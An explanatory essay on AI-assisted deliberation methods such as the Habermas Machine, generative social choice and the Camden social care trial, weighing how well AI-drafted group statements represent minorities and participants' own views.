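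Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Every group used the machine and none heard from experts, so the assembly can't show how the same people would have responded to ordinary discussion or to evidence.

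### A short list that represents each large group

A single statement suits a group that wants to agree, but several statements that contradict each other may be more useful to an official who wants to know what different people think.

Polis, an online platform that predates these language models, produces something like this. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that capture the main viewpoints. Governments in Taiwan and Australia have used it for national policy, according to *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025). However, Polis can only highlight statements that somebody submitted, and its analysis relies more on votes than on the reasons people give.

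Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) had a language model write new statements instead, in an earlier paper also called *Generative Social Choice*. They wanted the list of statements to represent every sizeable group in proportion to its size. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people.

The model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and it writes a statement that a group of a given size would rate as highly as possible. The process first looks for the statement that its 20 strongest supporters rate highest, going by the lowest rating among the 20. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the other 80.

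Suppose 20 boat owners would all rate some statement at 5 or better on a scale from 0 to 6. If the model does both tasks perfectly, at least one of them is guaranteed to be matched with a statement they rate 5 or better. Until the process set aside the first boat owner, all 20 were available, so it could have chosen the statement they all rate that highly. It must therefore have chosen a statement that 20 people, including this boat owner, rated 5 or better.

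The guarantee is limited, since one satisfied boat owner is enough to meet it and a group of 19 isn't covered. It also requires a model to predict perfectly and to find the best of all possible statements, and no model can do either. Boehmer and colleagues proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more mistakes. A group may then need more members than a fair share would require, or greater dissatisfaction, to be sure of being represented. They also limited the list's total length instead of the number of statements, so that a view held by nine people in ten would get nine-tenths of the space.

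In the original pilot, 100 US residents answered questions about abortion policy, which the process used GPT-4o to turn into five statements. Fish and colleagues showed these to 100 other people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Eighty-four of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 gave one of the top two ratings. The elaborate process may have helped a little, but the difference could be chance. Abortion is also a fairly easy test, because most Americans already know the main positions.

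### A public trial in Camden

In 2025–26, the London borough of Camden tried a similar sequence of open input, drafting and judgement for a project on adult social care. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) says that the project team analysed the responses, so the trial is better evidence about the procedure than about AI drafting.

More than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. The team grouped their answers into ten themes. A panel of 41 residents ranked the themes and proposed 142 actions, which the team condensed to 71. About 550 more residents then commented on the emerging findings. Thirty members of the panel returned to write what they expected of the council, central government and others, and could amend these expectations before voting. They had decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and every set of expectations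 got between 83% and 97%, or 25 to 29 people if all 30 voted.

In July 2026 Camden Council's Cabinet was asked in a report to note the expectations, back a campaign to influence national reform and recommend a debate of the full council. Noting the expectations doesn't commit the council to meeting them, but the council said the findings would inform its next social care strategy. It was already doing most of what residents had suggested, and came to the useful conclusion that it needed to explain its services better.

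The expectations may also have won high support partly because they are broad. For example, individuals are expected to act respectfully and with kindness, which few people would vote against. The panel's top-ranked action had been for the council to bring more care in-house, but the headings of the final list don't mention it. The panel may have reconsidered after discussing funding, since the council says that later sessions challenged some of the early ideas.

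The think tank Demos, which led the wider trial that included Camden, tested small online discussions without a human facilitator, in which software prompted people who hadn't spoken. Demos' reviewer reports in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that 83% to 93% of participants felt able to share their opinions, but that there were many silences. Several people also wanted to see each other during the audio-only parts. This wish fits the view in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The Habermas Machine leaves out those relationships by keeping participants apart, although privacy may help some people to be frank.

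### What the final vote can correct

In the bridge example, the smaller model might miss Ana's point about the nurses and predict that she prefers A to B. A would then beat each of the other two statements by three to two, and the participants might never see B. In that case, Ana could reject A when she votes, but she couldn't choose B.

Such mistakes are likely. In the abortion pilot, the model's predicted ratings were off by almost one point on the seven-point scale, and when two real ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 87% of the time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

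Participants can also influence the draft through their written criticisms. If Ana writes "start at 6:30" in a group of five, that will probably affect the next draft. In a group of a thousand, the effect of her sentence would depend on whether a model picks it out. Fish and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard, in which participants vote on each other's own statements alongside the AI's list. The organisers would reject the list if every member of any group large enough to deserve a statement would have been better served by the same participant-written one.

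Compromise can also weaken dissent even when the predictions are right. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the Habermas Machine gave to minorities, which made up 29% of a group on average. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, and the revised ones 36%. These results are reassuring about which side the statements took, but the measure places a text on a scale from disagreement to agreement. It doesn't show whether the text kept a particular reason, such as the nurses' shift change. After the discussions, people's views also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

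Large groups make the problem harder, because a statement that thousands of people can accept may have very little content. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. People could check the result at each stage. But if 50 of the 1,000 share an unusual concern and sit at random, about 60 tables will have none of them, and at nearly all the rest they will be heavily outnumbered. Their concern could disappear in the first round. A list of 20 statements would have room for it, since 50 people are one-twentieth of the group.

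On Habermolt, a website where AI proxies deliberate for their owners, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single group statement. They found that the most representative statements were too vague to act on. Telling a model to be specific raised the usefulness score from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 with one AI judge, and from 1.4 to 2.9 with another. But the judges disagreed about how this affected representativeness. One rated the specific version less representative than the ordinary version in 74% of comparisons, while the other rated it more representative in 87%. Nobody asked the owners which version represented them better, so it isn't clear that a statement has to be vague to be representative.

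*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing all of its views. Their reply works if the statement explains who disagrees and why. Officials should therefore publish the objections and the vote with the statement, especially if the losing side is small.

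Whoever runs the system also has a good deal of power over the result, because they choose the question, the models, the instructions and the voting rule. On Habermolt, changing one instruction turned a statement of principle into something close to a plan. The participants' vote limits this power, because the organiser can't claim their support for a statement they reject. But if participants would accept either of two statements, the organiser can decide the result by showing them only one. Publishing the instructions and all the candidate statements would make this easier to detect, and participants should be able to reject every draft or add one of their own.

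A vote by the participants is also weak evidence of what other people think. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) wrongly describes all 5,734 people in the Habermas Machine study as a representative sample. Most came from a crowdsourcing website, and only the 200 in the assembly were chosen to match the population. Using AI may also skew who takes part. The same paper describes a study in which people, particularly those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI facilitated. In Camden, 67% of the first group of respondents were women, and the panel was chosen at random from people who had already responded. Organisers can check whether the result appeals more widely by showing it to a new random sample, as Fish and colleagues did.

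### If agents wrote the opinions

These systems assume that the initial opinions come from people. Fish and colleagues excluded a few participants whose answers were written by a language model or showed very little effort, so their pilot can't show what happens when agents draft everyone's opinions.

If Ana types one line and her agent writes about congestion and regional productivity, nothing in the comment would lead the Habermas Machine to draft B or to predict that she would like it. If the other participants' agents write in a similar way, the candidate statements may reflect what the agents have in common. When Ana sees the result, she can object to the mention of regional productivity, but she can restore the 6:30 start only if she notices that it is missing and says so.

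So participants can use the final vote to remove what an agent added more easily than to recover what it left out. They can do neither if the agent also votes for them. On Habermolt, agents write the opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and their owners rarely intervene. When someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking until their agent moves it.

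People may approve AI-drafted statements too readily even when they cast their own votes. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said in two-thirds of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They may have learned something from the others. But Röttger and colleagues found that people often prefer a model's paragraph to their own even when it makes them sound more extreme, so the participants' preference doesn't prove that the group statement kept everything important.

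Participants have little need for an agent at this stage anyway, because the system asks for only a few sentences. AI may be more useful before people write them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), 1,173 Americans deliberated in groups of three. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them reflect without steering them. Their discussions scored higher for quality than those of people who had first reflected alone or not at all. The effect was modest, but it was largest where people disagreed. About 62% of the chatbot groups would likely score above the average group that hadn't reflected.

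Factual help may also improve people's proposals. The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) found that AI assistants with local knowledge raised the quality of residents' ideas on climate policy by about 37%. Council officers and a researcher scored the ideas without knowing which group had produced them. The report also warned that the assistants might interrupt discussion and make people less confident.

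An organiser could combine this kind of help with a better ballot. Ana would talk to the chatbot, write her few sentences herself, and see them again beside the group's draft. Before ranking anything, she would answer "What is missing?" If she wrote that the closed hours should start at 6:30, the organiser could add a version with that change to the ballot.
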